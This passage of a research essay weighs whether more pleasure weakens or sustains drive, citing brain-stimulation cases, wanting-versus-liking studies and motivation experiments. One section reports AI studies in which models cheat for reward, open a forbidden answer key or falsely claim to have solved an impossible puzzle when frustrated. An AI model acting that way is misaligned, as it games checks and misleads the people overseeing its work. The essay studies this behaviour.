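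The brief increases in current never brought her to orgasm. During stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and lost sensation, and her verbal abilities deteriorated. Over two years, her use became associated with anxiety attacks, a feeling of unreality and almost complete inactivity. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded it back. These are signs of compulsion rather than bliss, though the stimulation was partly pleasant at first and she later tried to escape it. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* goes further, saying that her husband and children no longer interested her at all. The passage of the case report that Mind Hacks quotes mentions only neglected "family commitments", which she could have neglected while still caring about her family.

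### Wanting without liking

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argue that the brain has separate processes for *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, and *liking*, the pleasure of receiving it. Wanting in this sense is an urge rather than a considered desire. A cue such as the sight of a drug often triggers it, and people can feel it for something they would rather avoid.

To test the difference, researchers need a measure of liking that doesn't depend on how hard an animal works. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes one based on facial expressions. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and so do apes, monkeys and rats. An experimenter can therefore put a drop of sugar solution into a rat's mouth and count the licks and gapes, even if the rat would never have gone to get the sugar.

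In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger, produced pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues expected rats without dopamine to stop liking sugar. They destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two areas important for motivation. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but their faces still showed a normal liking for sugar. They could still learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that didn't act on dopamine could increase their liking.

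When dopamine activity was increased, rats pursued and ate more food, but their facial reactions showed no increase in liking. Similarly, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want rewards, including other drugs, without reducing how much they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they were apathetic about rewards.

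Cocaine users have wanted the drug even when they could report no pleasure from it. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge cite, users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either, and insisted that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally. Yet they kept pressing the cocaine button more often.

Robinson and Berridge's *incentive-sensitization theory* extends this to addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues, and this change can last for years. Wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines. The theory applies to only a minority of users. About 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who abuse drugs in their youth later stop without help.

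### Small sites that amplify pleasure

To find what produces liking if dopamine doesn't, researchers have injected tiny amounts of drugs into different parts of rats' brains and watched the animals' faces. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, a 2026 study, uses the term *hedonic hotspots* for the sites where this increases liking. They occupy small parts of larger structures, including one quarter of the inner shell of the nucleus accumbens and the rear half of the ventral pallidum, which lies further back in the same circuit. The study adds a hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, where muscimol and drugs that act on opioid or orexin receptors made rats like sugar more.

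It is easier to make an animal want more than to make it enjoy more, perhaps because the brain's wanting systems are larger than its liking systems. Berridge and Robinson, quoted in *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, call the wanting systems "large and robust" and the liking systems "smaller and fragile". When Susana Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid into the hotspot in the shell of the nucleus accumbens, rats liked sugar more and also ate more. Injections elsewhere in the shell could make them eat more without liking the sugar more.

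The hotspot result is the most direct evidence that more pleasure can come with more drive, but it doesn't settle whether a permanent change would have the same effect. The injections wore off, and they made a particular taste more enjoyable when the rat received it, rather than making the rat content all the time. The extra pleasure also comes from eating, so the rat has good reason to continue. An injection that made an empty cage equally pleasant might not send the rat to the food, for the same reason that Dubey and colleagues' contented maze agent stayed where it was.

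In the lever experiments, a rat that pressed 5,000 times an hour certainly wanted the next pulse, but because wanting is separate from liking, its pressing doesn't show how the last one felt. Berridge and Valenstein tested this directly in 1991 by stimulating the hypothalamus of rats in a way that made them eat, then watching their faces when they tasted sugar. The rats' expressions showed no extra liking, and if anything more dislike. Some electrodes surely do produce pleasure, as the patients' reports suggest, but it was hasty to call every site an animal will work to stimulate a "pleasure centre".

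### How secure is the distinction?

Robinson and Berridge think most researchers who study emotion now accept that dopamine isn't the source of pleasure, but some addiction researchers still write as if it were. They cite Nora Volkow and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that reduced dopamine release makes drugs less euphoric for people with addictions. George Koob and others have developed a rival account, in which people stay addicted mainly because they take drugs to escape the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for this reason, but point out that people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

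Rolls (2025) makes a more basic objection in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. He argues that genes specify certain rewards, such as sweet tastes when an animal is hungry, and that this one specification explains both why the animal works for them and why getting them feels good. Evolution would then need only one set of goals for motivation and emotion. Rolls also doubts the facial measure, because licking and gaping may be brainstem reflexes that have little to do with how much an animal values food. He thinks researchers should judge that value by what the animal will do to get the food.

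The second point is a reasonable caution about rats, but it can't explain the results from Parkinson's patients, who rated their milkshakes in words. The first point doesn't rule out separating wanting from liking either. One thermostat can control both a boiler and a fan, and either machine can still break down without the other. Rolls is probably right that wanting and liking usually rise and fall together in healthy animals. The experiments that separate them mostly involve brain damage, drugs or addiction, so raising pleasure in an intact brain would probably change drive too, though not necessarily weaken it.

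### Four combinations

If wanting and liking can vary separately, there are four extreme combinations:

| | High liking | Low liking |
|---|---|---|
| **High wanting** | Rats with an opioid in the accumbens hotspot enjoy sugar more and eat more | Cocaine users keep pressing for a dose they can't feel |
| **Low wanting** | Rats without dopamine enjoy sugar in their mouths but never go to get it | People who have eaten a food until they are full find it no longer pleasant and stop seeking it |

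The rats without dopamine enjoyed sugar about as much as normal rats, so "high" there means their liking was intact, not raised. They are still the best illustration of what someone who fears contentment might imagine, an animal that can enjoy rewards but doesn't pursue them. But their lack of pursuit was caused by the loss of dopamine, not by their pleasure. Increasing liking doesn't have to cause the same condition, though it doesn't prevent it either.

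The woman with the thalamic electrode doesn't fit neatly into one cell, because she apparently began with high wanting and high liking and moved towards wanting with much less pleasure. Her drive was enormous throughout, but she spent nearly all of it on adjusting the stimulator's dial. Satisfaction and finishing what one starts, the two outcomes that matter here, therefore require drive that is both intact and directed at goals other than the pleasure itself.

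### Cheerful people with plenty of drive

Some people seem to have both high mood and high drive throughout their lives. Psychiatrists call this a *hyperthymic temperament*. People with it are cheerful, energetic, confident and sociable, and often need little sleep. Researchers usually identify them with a questionnaire developed by Hagop Akiskal and colleagues.

Hyperthymic people show that good mood and strong drive can occur together, but they are weaker evidence than they seem about how raising mood affects drive. Hyperthymia is defined partly by high energy, so an equally cheerful person without ambitions wouldn't count as hyperthymic. Studying only hyperthymic people therefore can't show how often good mood comes without drive. Their energy might also cause their good mood. Researchers have linked the temperament to bipolar disorder, and people with the energy to start many projects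 don't necessarily finish them.

Deep brain stimulation, in which a battery under the skin sends current to implanted electrodes, lets doctors change a patient's mood and observe the effects. *How happy is too happy?*, a 2012 paper by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, discusses a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. According to Nautilus, Synofzik tried different voltages after the patient's battery needed replacing and asked him to rate his feelings out of 10.

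At 1 volt, the man rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts, they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts, he called it "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose back to 7. They settled on 3 volts, which put him at a roughly normal level. The next day he felt fine but asked for a higher setting, because he wanted to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The man later stopped coming to his check-ups for unknown reasons.

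One of Synofzik's reasons was that good events should still be able to feel good. Someone whose happiness is already at 10 has no room for it to rise when things go well, and Rayo and Becker's forager has the same difficulty when every haul beats her benchmark. That would matter for drive if people choose what to do by how much happier it makes them. But this argument concerns what might happen over months at 4 volts, and the man spent only a short time at that setting. His ratings don't show whether he would have worked harder, given up sooner or stayed at home enjoying himself.

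His request is also hard to interpret. It could have been a sensible preference from someone who had been anxious for years and had just discovered how well he could feel. Or the current may have created the urge, as in the woman with the thalamic electrode. He asked once and accepted the refusal, which makes a compulsion less likely.

Other patients have responded differently. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes one who smiled and felt euphoric when doctors stimulated the ventral striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens. Another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder was very happy with her treatment even though it hadn't reduced her symptoms, which suggests that a better mood doesn't always bring better functioning.

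Doctors who treat depression by stimulating the brain with electrodes disagree about whether to aim for pleasure. Helen Mayberg stimulates an area of the cortex that she believes is overactive in depression. She compares the effect to taking a foot off the brake, and told Nautilus that stimulating the reward system would produce people who demand more and more current. One of her patients, who had once had a drinking problem, went home and did little but wait for the electrodes to make her euphoric, until Mayberg explained that they wouldn't. Schlaepfer thinks that the loss of pleasure is the central symptom of depression, and that desire and enjoyment power the rest of the mind. His team stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway of the reward system. He said that none of those patients had become abnormally elated, and that too much current caused, at worst, a tingling like that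 from too much coffee.

If Schlaepfer is right, restoring pleasure could also restore drive. But his patients started out severely depressed. Lifting someone from misery to normal may increase their drive even if lifting them from normal to intense pleasure would reduce it. Nobody has tried to lift healthy people above normal this way because of the costs and risks of surgery.

### One woman with very little pain or worry

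Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from Scotland, came to scientists' attention because she needed almost no painkillers after hand surgery at about 66. Abdella Habib, James Cox and colleagues described her case in 2019. She lacks part of *FAAH-OUT*, a stretch of DNA next to the gene *FAAH*, and has a common variant of *FAAH*. *FAAH* produces an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a molecule that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the comparison group's.

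Cameron had the lowest possible scores on standard anxiety and depression questionnaires. She reported burning herself without noticing until she smelled the flesh, and she said she often forgot words and mislaid things. Yet she had a career and raised a family. Her life refutes the strongest form of the worry, that nobody so free of anxiety and low mood could pursue ordinary goals.

The case can't establish that the mutation leaves drive unchanged. The researchers tested her pain and asked about her mood, but they didn't measure how long she would persist at something difficult, and nobody can know how driven she would have been without the mutation. Low anxiety and an absence of depression also aren't the same as intense pleasure. Drug trials are another reason for caution, because some drugs that block the FAAH enzyme raise anandamide much more than her mutation does but have mostly failed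 to relieve pain. Either the mutation has other effects that matter, or it works only when someone has had it from birth.

Journals also publish single cases because they are striking. A patient who became compulsive or a cheerful woman who feels no pain is worth publishing, but a hundred patients who became slightly happier and carried on as usual might never be reported. The published cases therefore show that these outcomes are possible, but not how typical they are. A better test would switch patients' stimulators between two settings without telling them which was on, and measure both their mood and how long they kept working at a hard task.

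### Changing a language model's mood

Researchers can already run tests like this on language models, whose internal states are easier to alter. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who steered a model towards desperation. The model's rate of cheating to get its reward then rose from 5% to 70%.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* used ordinary conversation to change the state of the model Gemma 3 27B. The user rejected every answer Gemma gave, however good it was. A second model rated the frustration in Gemma's final reply from 0 to 10. After four rejections of its answers to everyday requests, the average rating was 4.58, compared with 0.33 in similar conversations without rejections.

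Gemma then had chances to misbehave by opening a forbidden answer key, claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, agreeing with something false, or quitting. It misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key, so rejection had little effect on whether Gemma quit.

Next, the researchers trained versions of Gemma to be less frustrated. They trained one version on 6,000 of its own correct maths solutions, narrated calmly, and on 1,500 examples in which it found and fixed a mistake. They trained another to adopt a joyful persona, and a third on invented documents that presented failure in a better light. They then showed each version the same conversations, and separately tested how often it corrected a wrong step in a maths solution.

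| Training | Misbehaviour after seven rejections | Correction of wrong steps, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | – |
| Calm solutions and fixing mistakes | 46% | 3.3 to 5.5 points better |
| Calm solutions only | 53% | 2.0 to 3.2 points worse |
| Joyful persona | 36% | 5.2 points worse |
| Documents about failure | 26% | 22.7 points worse |

The joyful version cheated much less, but it also caught only 24.5% of planted errors, against 40.5% for the original. This resembles the worry that contented people might stop noticing problems. Practice at fixing mistakes seems to have prevented this in the calm version, so a designer could perhaps lower frustration and protect error correction by separate means. The tone of the solutions hardly mattered, since neutral narration also lowered frustration.

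These results come from one model, and the researchers trained the joyful version only once. Most of the improvement in behaviour also appeared after neutral conversations, so the training may have made Gemma better behaved in general, with calmness as a side effect. Steering Gemma towards desperation didn't make it misbehave more, although the steering was weak. Quitting was only one of four kinds of misbehaviour, so the overall rates are a poor measure of persistence.

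It isn't clear that language models have anything like separate wanting and liking. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained models to find rewarded squares in a maze and extracted the internal patterns for reward and punishment. The two patterns were almost exact opposites. Adding the punishment pattern made models describe themselves more negatively, doubt themselves, refuse requests and repeatedly go back over their work, while adding the reward pattern did the reverse. Mood and willingness to carry on seem to lie on a single scale, so a designer who raised one would raise the other.

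*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* found a hint of separation between valence and choice at an earlier stage of training. The researchers attached positive or negative steering to one of two meaningless "zones", then turned it off and asked OLMo-2-32B to choose between them. The finished model preferred the zone that had come with positive steering, even when the visible text was identical. The model's earliest version had nearly the same internal pattern for good and bad states, but that pattern barely affected its choices. It began to affect them mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

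## Do people who enjoy the pursuit persist longer?

People who enjoy working towards a goal tend to persist longer, although the experimental effects are small and few studies followed people until they reached the goal. Pleasure from imagining success, or from being ahead of schedule, can make people ease off instead. Whether pleasure sustains effort seems to depend mainly on whether people have to keep working to get more of it.

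### Keeping a resolution

Woolley et al. (2025), in *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, followed 2,000 American adults who had made a New Year's resolution, 577 of whom answered all four surveys over the year. Participants rated how enjoyable, engaging and positive they found working on the resolution, and how useful, important and life-changing they thought it was. Enjoyment resembles a pursuit reward, and importance resembles an attainment reward. In the later surveys, participants also rated how well they had stuck to the resolution.

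Enjoyment predicted adherence at the next survey throughout the year, and importance never did. For each standard deviation of extra enjoyment in January, adherence in April was about 0.22 standard deviations higher. The later figures were 0.10 and 0.08, perhaps partly because those analyses could control for earlier adherence. People who completed their resolution had also enjoyed it more at the start than those who didn't (5.73 against 5.18 out of 7), while the two groups had rated its importance almost equally. If enjoying a pursuit usually kept people from finishing it, those who finished should have enjoyed it less.

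But the association came mostly from differences between people. Those who generally enjoyed their resolutions kept them better, which doesn't show that someone would persist longer if the same resolution became more fun. Most of the resolutions were also about exercise, diet or money, which often have no last step that would end the enjoyment. In the final survey, 78% of respondents said they were still pursuing their resolutions. They were more like an agent whose goals keep reappearing than one with a single goal and nothing after it.

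Two more studies by Woolley et al. gave similar results. Among 267 Chinese adults, enjoyment predicted adherence a month later but importance didn't. However, answers to the three questions about importance agreed poorly with each other, which could have hidden a real effect of importance. Among 439 people who wanted to walk more, those one standard deviation above average in enjoyment took about 1,250 more steps a day. The steps were recorded in the two weeks before the survey, so people who walked a lot may have come to like it.

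The best evidence that enjoyment causes persistence is an experiment with a phone app that rates the healthiness of food and cosmetics. The researchers described it to some participants as a fun game and to others as a source of useful information. Over the next day, the first group scanned 11.6 products on average and the second 9.2. The difference was 0.21 standard deviations ($d = 0.21$), which psychologists usually call small. No group received a neutral description, so the difference may have arisen because the emphasis on usefulness put people off.

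These studies replicate and extend a 2017 paper by Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach, whose study of resolutions had only 96 participants and lasted two months. Chicago Booth's *Want your New Year’s Resolution to stick?* describes five studies in that paper. Enjoyment also predicted how long people persisted in a single session of studying or exercise, according to the abstract reprinted in Lewis's *Whatever you want* (2017). Freethink's *Focus on right now, not the distant future, to stay motivated* reports a related experiment in which gym-goers picked from a list of similarly difficult weightlifting exercises. Those who had to choose a fun one did more repetitions than those who had to choose the most useful one.

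Discounting could explain why enjoyment matters more than importance once people have started. If someone discounts rewards by 1% a day, a reward a year away is worth less than 3% of its full value, while today's enjoyment counts in full. Yet people don't seem to expect enjoyment to matter more. In a follow-up by Woolley et al., 90% of participants said they would choose a resolution because it was important in the long run. Participants in another follow-up tended to predict that importance would also matter more than enjoyment for sticking to a healthy diet.

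### Learning to like effort

Some goals are unpleasant to pursue, so a designer might try to make the effort itself rewarding. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that people and animals tend to avoid effort, but that the same outcome can be more rewarding when it takes effort. Robert Eisenberger's 1992 theory of *learned industriousness* proposes that if hard work repeatedly leads to reward, the feeling of working hard becomes rewarding too. In early experiments, rats and children persisted longer at a task if they had previously been rewarded for hard work instead of easy work.

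*Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory on 121 students. For about 15 minutes, the students watched a series of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the letter shown one, two or three places earlier. One group earned more for harder versions and for greater effort, which the researchers inferred from changes in the timing of the heartbeat. The other group received random amounts. Everyone then chose how difficult a series of sums would be, from 1 to 5, knowing they would get no money or feedback.

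Students who had earned money for effort chose an average difficulty of 3.10, compared with 2.87 in the other group. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how good the students thought they were at maths. Five online experiments, with 1,457 people in total, rewarded difficulty alone. Only two of the five found a significant effect, but the combined effect was clearer ($d = 0.22$, 95% CI 0.12 to 0.33). The rewarded groups were about as accurate as the others at each level of difficulty, so they weren't just choosing hard sums and then guessing.

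A 2024 study by Hause Lin and colleagues separated rewards for effort from rewards for good performance. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) describe the results as similar to those of Clay and colleagues but weaker.

People who choose hard tasks may like effort or only want it, since wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain. To test which, Kraus and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the smiling muscles of 194 people as they did sums. Those who had previously earned money for effort showed more activity after hard sums than people whose payments had been random, but no more before or during them. They did not report wanting or liking the sums more than the others did.

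If the muscle activity reflected pleasure, people felt it just after the work, when they had earlier been paid. Rewarding effort may therefore make it pleasant to have worked without making the work itself more enjoyable. The experiment doesn't show whether this helps people persist, because everyone did the same number of sums.

Practice alone doesn't seem to make effort attractive. *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* tested students who did eight weeks of intense exercise and found no reliable change in how much they valued physical effort, how their brains responded to it, or how hard they chose to work at a different task. This result doesn't directly contradict Eisenberger's theory, which requires effort to lead to reward.

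### Praise for each step

Garg and Schooler (2026), in *Breaking Procrastination Down*, measured how much people wanted to continue and whether they finished. They asked 238 people to spend 15 minutes on a task they had been putting off. One of the three groups just worked on the task. The other two recalled the satisfaction of crossing items off a list, then broke their task into three to five steps. One of these two groups also saw a message such as "You did it! Nice going!" after each step.

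| Group | How actively people were working after 8 minutes | Desire to continue after 8 minutes | Finished within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 6.43 | 4.27 | 91.1% |
| Steps | 8.01 | 6.49 | 95.1% |
| Steps and praise | 8.38 | 7.43 | 92.2% |

Praise increased the desire to continue ($d = 0.43$ compared with steps alone), but it made no significant difference to how actively people worked or whether they finished. Nearly everyone finished, so there was little room for praise to raise the completion rate. Those who finished hadn't reported a significantly stronger desire to continue than those who didn't, but only 17 people didn't finish, so the comparison is weak.

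Garg and Schooler also didn't assign people to groups at random. They advertised the three versions separately under the same description, and participants picked one. The groups were similar in mood and in how unpleasant they found their tasks at the start, but they could have differed in other ways.

### Can rewards spoil a pursuit?

Rewards can also make people less interested in something they already enjoy. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised a certificate to some preschool children who liked drawing. A week or two later, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no promise. Psychologists call this the *undermining effect*.

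Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments in a 1999 review. Many of them measured how much people kept doing a task in their free time after the rewards had stopped. Rewards for working on a task reduced this free-time activity by 0.40 standard deviations and rewards for completing it by 0.36, so pursuit and attainment rewards were about equally harmful by this measure. Praise increased free-time activity by 0.33 standard deviations.

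Eisenberger was one of the review's main critics, along with David Pierce and Judy Cameron. In a 2001 reanalysis, Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko found that rewards increased people's motivation for dull tasks. On interesting tasks, rewards reduced motivation mainly when they were tangible, promised in advance and only loosely related to how well people did. Deci and his colleagues replied that people have little interest in a dull task for rewards to undermine. Both sides therefore agree that promising to pay people for something they already enjoy can reduce their motivation, which is the case that matters most here.

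The undermining effect and learned industriousness can both be real, since someone could come to like a particular task less while becoming more willing to work hard in general. Clay and colleagues tested people on sums because they thought payment might have reduced interest in the memory task.

The resolution study offers only limited evidence on this dispute. Rating a resolution as important didn't predict lower enjoyment later in the year, but importance isn't the same as payment. Woolley et al. contrast this lack of conflict between enjoyment and importance with a study of cadets at West Point, the American military academy, where those who wanted both to develop themselves and to get a good job were less likely to stay in the military.

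The undermining effect may be less of a threat to a permanent pursuit reward than it looks, because the experiments mostly measure what people do after rewards stop. Adding a pursuit reward and later removing it would still be risky.

### A score for every chair

A running score rewards people for progress without paying them. In *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs*, Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (2026) had 353 people design chairs on a screen by choosing materials and moving sliders. After a practice round, participants spent five minutes making chairs that were cheerful, dependable or unique. They then spent another five minutes on the same goal, with a score from 0 to 100 shown after every change. For about half, the score measured how closely a chair resembled those that earlier participants had made for the same goal. For the rest, it followed an arbitrary pattern.

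With a score on the screen, people made about 25 more changes, took less time over each and stayed longer with the same feature. Their chairs also became less varied, though the drop was far smaller than if everyone had converged on the highest-scoring design. The scored round always came last, so practice might explain the faster changes, and people may have been running out of ideas. Staying with one feature also isn't the same as persisting with a goal. Rounds had a set length, so the experiment couldn't show whether a score makes people work for longer.

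The comparison between the two kinds of score is more reliable, because both groups saw theirs in the same round. Average scores rose by about 19 points when the score was relevant to the goal and about 10 when it wasn't. People with an arbitrary score mostly kept designing for the goal. Unlike the agent in CoastRunners, which had only points to pursue, they had their own idea of what a cheerful chair looked like. The score also applied only to the current chair and didn't accumulate, so they couldn't keep adding points by moving a slider back and forth.

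Among people making unique chairs, the relevant score seemed no more useful than the arbitrary one, which makes sense because that score rewarded copying what others had done. Some participants also said that the score distracted them, made them anxious or took away their sense of control, so a pursuit reward can apparently make the pursuit less enjoyable for some people.

### Imagining success

Pleasure can also come before any work. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) reports four experiments on fantasising about a desired future. People had less energy after positive fantasies than after fantasies that questioned the desired future, negative fantasies or neutral ones. The neutral comparison suggests that positive fantasies lower energy, and not just that doubts raise it. In the fourth experiment, energy dropped more when the fantasy concerned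 a more pressing need.

Measures of energy in this research include self-reports and systolic blood pressure, the pressure when the heart contracts. Sevincer and Oettingen (2014) explain that the heart and blood vessels respond less strongly after positive fantasies, and so supply the body with less of the oxygen and nutrients it needs for effort. But blood pressure also falls when people relax, and relaxed people won't necessarily give up. Oettingen, Mayer and Portnow (2016) cite more direct evidence that low energy after positive fantasies leads to less effort and worse performance. They also cite studies in which spontaneous fantasies predicted low effort and little success in education, relationships and health.

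Oettingen was an author of most of those studies, so more independent replications would help. Unlike fantasies, positive expectations based on past performance don't predict low effort. Someone who expects to pass an exam because she passed the last three has a reason to keep studying, while someone who enjoys imagining that she has passed may feel as if she already has.

The British Psychological Society quotes the conclusion that fantasies will "sap job-seekers of the energy to pound the pavement." This is like a mild delusion box, since the job-seeker gets some of the pleasure of a new job without applying for one. But fantasies don't always weaken drive. In two experiments by Sevincer, Busatta and Oettingen (2014), people imagined doing well on a task and then thought about their present situation. This changed their energy in line with how likely they thought success was. The change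 carried over to unrelated tasks, affecting how hard they squeezed a handgrip in one experiment and how much effort they put into a get-well letter in the other.

### Getting ahead of schedule

Even real progress can make people ease off. Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed in 1990 that people feel good when they approach a goal faster than they expected, and bad when they approach it more slowly. This resembles a reward prediction error, except that it concerns the speed of progress. In their theory, people respond to unexpectedly fast progress by *coasting*, or working less hard, as cruise control reduces engine power when a car goes too fast.

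Suppose a writer has 20 days to write 10,000 words and plans to write 500 a day. After five days she has 4,000 words instead of 2,500, and feels good about it. She can now slow down to 400 a day and still finish on time, with more time for other things. If she slows down to 300, she will be 1,500 words short at the deadline. Coasting therefore reduces effort, but whether it stops people from finishing depends on how far they slow down and whether they speed up again later.

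In a 2010 study, Daniel Fulford and colleagues found some direct evidence for coasting. People repeatedly rated their progress and effort on their own goals, and they tended to put in less effort after making more progress than they had expected. This tendency was weaker in people with bipolar disorder, which fits the link between that condition and unusually persistent drive.

The effect of feeling good about progress also depends on how far away the goal is. Maria Louro, Rik Pieters and Marcel Zeelenberg tested this in 2007 with a diary study and two experiments. Positive feelings about progress made people work harder when they were far from their goal, but ease off and put more effort into other goals when they were close to it. Negative feelings had the opposite effects. Louro and colleagues attribute this to people's expectations of success. In their account, people who make good progress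 early on conclude that the goal is achievable, while those near the end conclude that they no longer need much effort to reach it.

### What does the pleasure depend on?

A simple explanation could reconcile many of these results. Pleasure should help people persist if they can get more of it only by working, and make them less likely to persist if they can get it without working. The table compares this explanation with the evidence.

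| Evidence | How to get more of the pleasure | Result | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley et al., resolutions | Keep working on the resolution | Better adherence | Yes, though the evidence is only correlational |
| Woolley et al., phone app | Scan more products | More products scanned | Yes |
| Clay and colleagues | Work harder, until payments stop | Harder choices after payments stop | Only if effort has become rewarding in itself |
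| Kraus and colleagues | Finish a hard sum | More smiling-muscle activity afterwards | Unclear, as everyone did the same sums |
| Deci, Koestner and Ryan | Do the task, until payments stop | Less activity after payments stop | No, it can't explain why interest falls below the unpaid group's |
| Garg and Schooler | Finish another step | More desire to continue, but no more people finish | Only for the desire to continue |
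| Nath and colleagues | Improve the chair | Higher scores | Yes for direction, unclear for persistence |
| Kappes and Oettingen | Keep imagining | Less energy | Yes |
| Louro and colleagues, far from the goal | Make more progress | More effort | Yes |
| Louro and colleagues, close to the goal | Make more progress | Less effort | No |

The last two rows are the most informative because the pleasure comes from progress in both, yet effort changes in opposite directions. The explanation therefore has to include how much people think they still have to do. People also use their pleasure in progress to judge how they are doing, and near the end they take it as a sign that they can slow down. A designer who rewarded progress might avoid this by rewarding the last steps more heavily, or by making the reward depend on effort instead of how much remains.

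Imagination hinders pursuit mainly when people imagine the result. In experiments that Shelley Taylor and colleagues described in 1998, students who pictured studying for an exam later studied more and got better grades than students who pictured receiving a good grade. The first group may not have enjoyed what they imagined, so this is better evidence that imagining the work helps than that pleasure helps.

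A better test would keep the pleasure the same and change only what people had to do to get it. Katherine Milkman, Julia Minson and Kevin Volpp came close in a 2014 study of gym members, using gripping audiobooks. One group could listen only at the gym. A second group had the audiobooks on their own devices and was encouraged to save them for the gym, and a control group got no audiobooks. At first, the first group went to the gym 51% more often than the control group, and the second went 29% more often. Both effects shrank over the following weeks, particularly after Thanksgiving.

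## Can a redesigned reward give satisfaction that lasts?

A redesigned reward could satisfy an agent permanently if satisfaction depends on the amount of reward, or on how the reward compares with a baseline that learning can't change. If satisfaction is reward prediction error, no fixed redesign can make it last, because an agent that learns will come to expect the new reward. Evidence from people suggests a mixture, because surprise strongly affects their moods but doesn't seem to explain all of them.

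### Happiness as surprise

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose that an agent's happiness is its reward prediction error:

$$\text{happiness} = r + \gamma \hat V(h') - \hat V(h)$$

Here $h$ is everything the agent has experienced so far, $h'$ is the same history plus the latest step, and $\hat V$ is the agent's estimate of value. They call the reward itself pleasure. One reason they separate happiness from pleasure is that a baseline shift leaves the agent's problem unchanged, so they don't think it should change how happy the agent is.

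On this definition, happiness depends on news as well as reward. In one of the paper's examples, a passenger on a budget airline gets a free drink just before the crew announces that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but the announcement lowers her estimate of everything to come, so she is unhappy overall. Conversely, someone pursuing a goal through dull, unpaid work could be happy if they learned each day that the result would be better than they had thought.

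The trouble starts when expectations become accurate. By the Bellman equation, the true value of a situation is $V(h) = E[r + \gamma V(h')]$. An agent that knows this value therefore has an average happiness of

$$E[r + \gamma V(h') - V(h)] = V(h) - V(h) = 0$$

Suppose an agent has an even chance of receiving 10 or 0, with no later rewards. If it expects 5, its happiness is 5 or −5, which averages 0. If it expects only 4, its happiness is 6 or −4, which averages 1, but after enough attempts it will learn to expect 5.

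The same thing happens to every fixed change in reward, including a pursuit reward. Suppose an agent stays in one place, has a discount factor of 0.99, and corrects its estimate of future reward by a tenth of each error. If a designer adds 0.9 to its reward at every step, its first error is 0.9. The estimate then climbs towards 90, and the error halves about every 690 steps. The errors add up to $90/0.1 = 900$, because each one raises the estimate by a tenth of its size. A slower learner would get more happiness from the same change, but the total would still be finite, so the average over a long enough life would approach 0.

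An agent could stay happy by always underestimating its future reward. If it fixes its estimate for every situation below the value of receiving the lowest possible reward forever, every step turns out better than it expected. But Daswani and Leike note that this agent wouldn't take any sensible actions. Milder pessimism can also make an agent less happy. In another of their examples, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or lose 1 by moving to a place where every step gives 2. A pessimistic agent never moves, so its happiness stays at 0 forever. An optimistic agent moves and is unhappy for one step, then happy for many until its estimate becomes accurate.

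The other way to make satisfaction last is to keep increasing the reward. Suppose an agent cares only about its next reward, which grows by 1 at every step, and again corrects its estimate by a tenth of each error. The estimate eventually stays 10 below the reward, so the agent is permanently happy. This works only because the agent never learns to expect the increase. If it did, its rewards would have to grow faster still to keep it happy.

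### What gamblers report

People's moods do behave somewhat like prediction errors. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people to make 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three choices, participants rated how happy they were at that moment. On average they turned £20 into £28.51, but their happiness didn't rise. (It went from 60 to 54 out of 100, which could easily be chance.) The equation that best predicted their ratings was

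$$H_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-j}C_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-j}E_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-j}\delta_j$$

where $C$ is a certain amount that the person chose, $E$ is the average payout of a gamble they chose, and $\delta$ is how far the outcome was above or below that average. The forgetting factor, $\lambda$, makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a reward from five choices ago had only about 8% of the effect of a new one.

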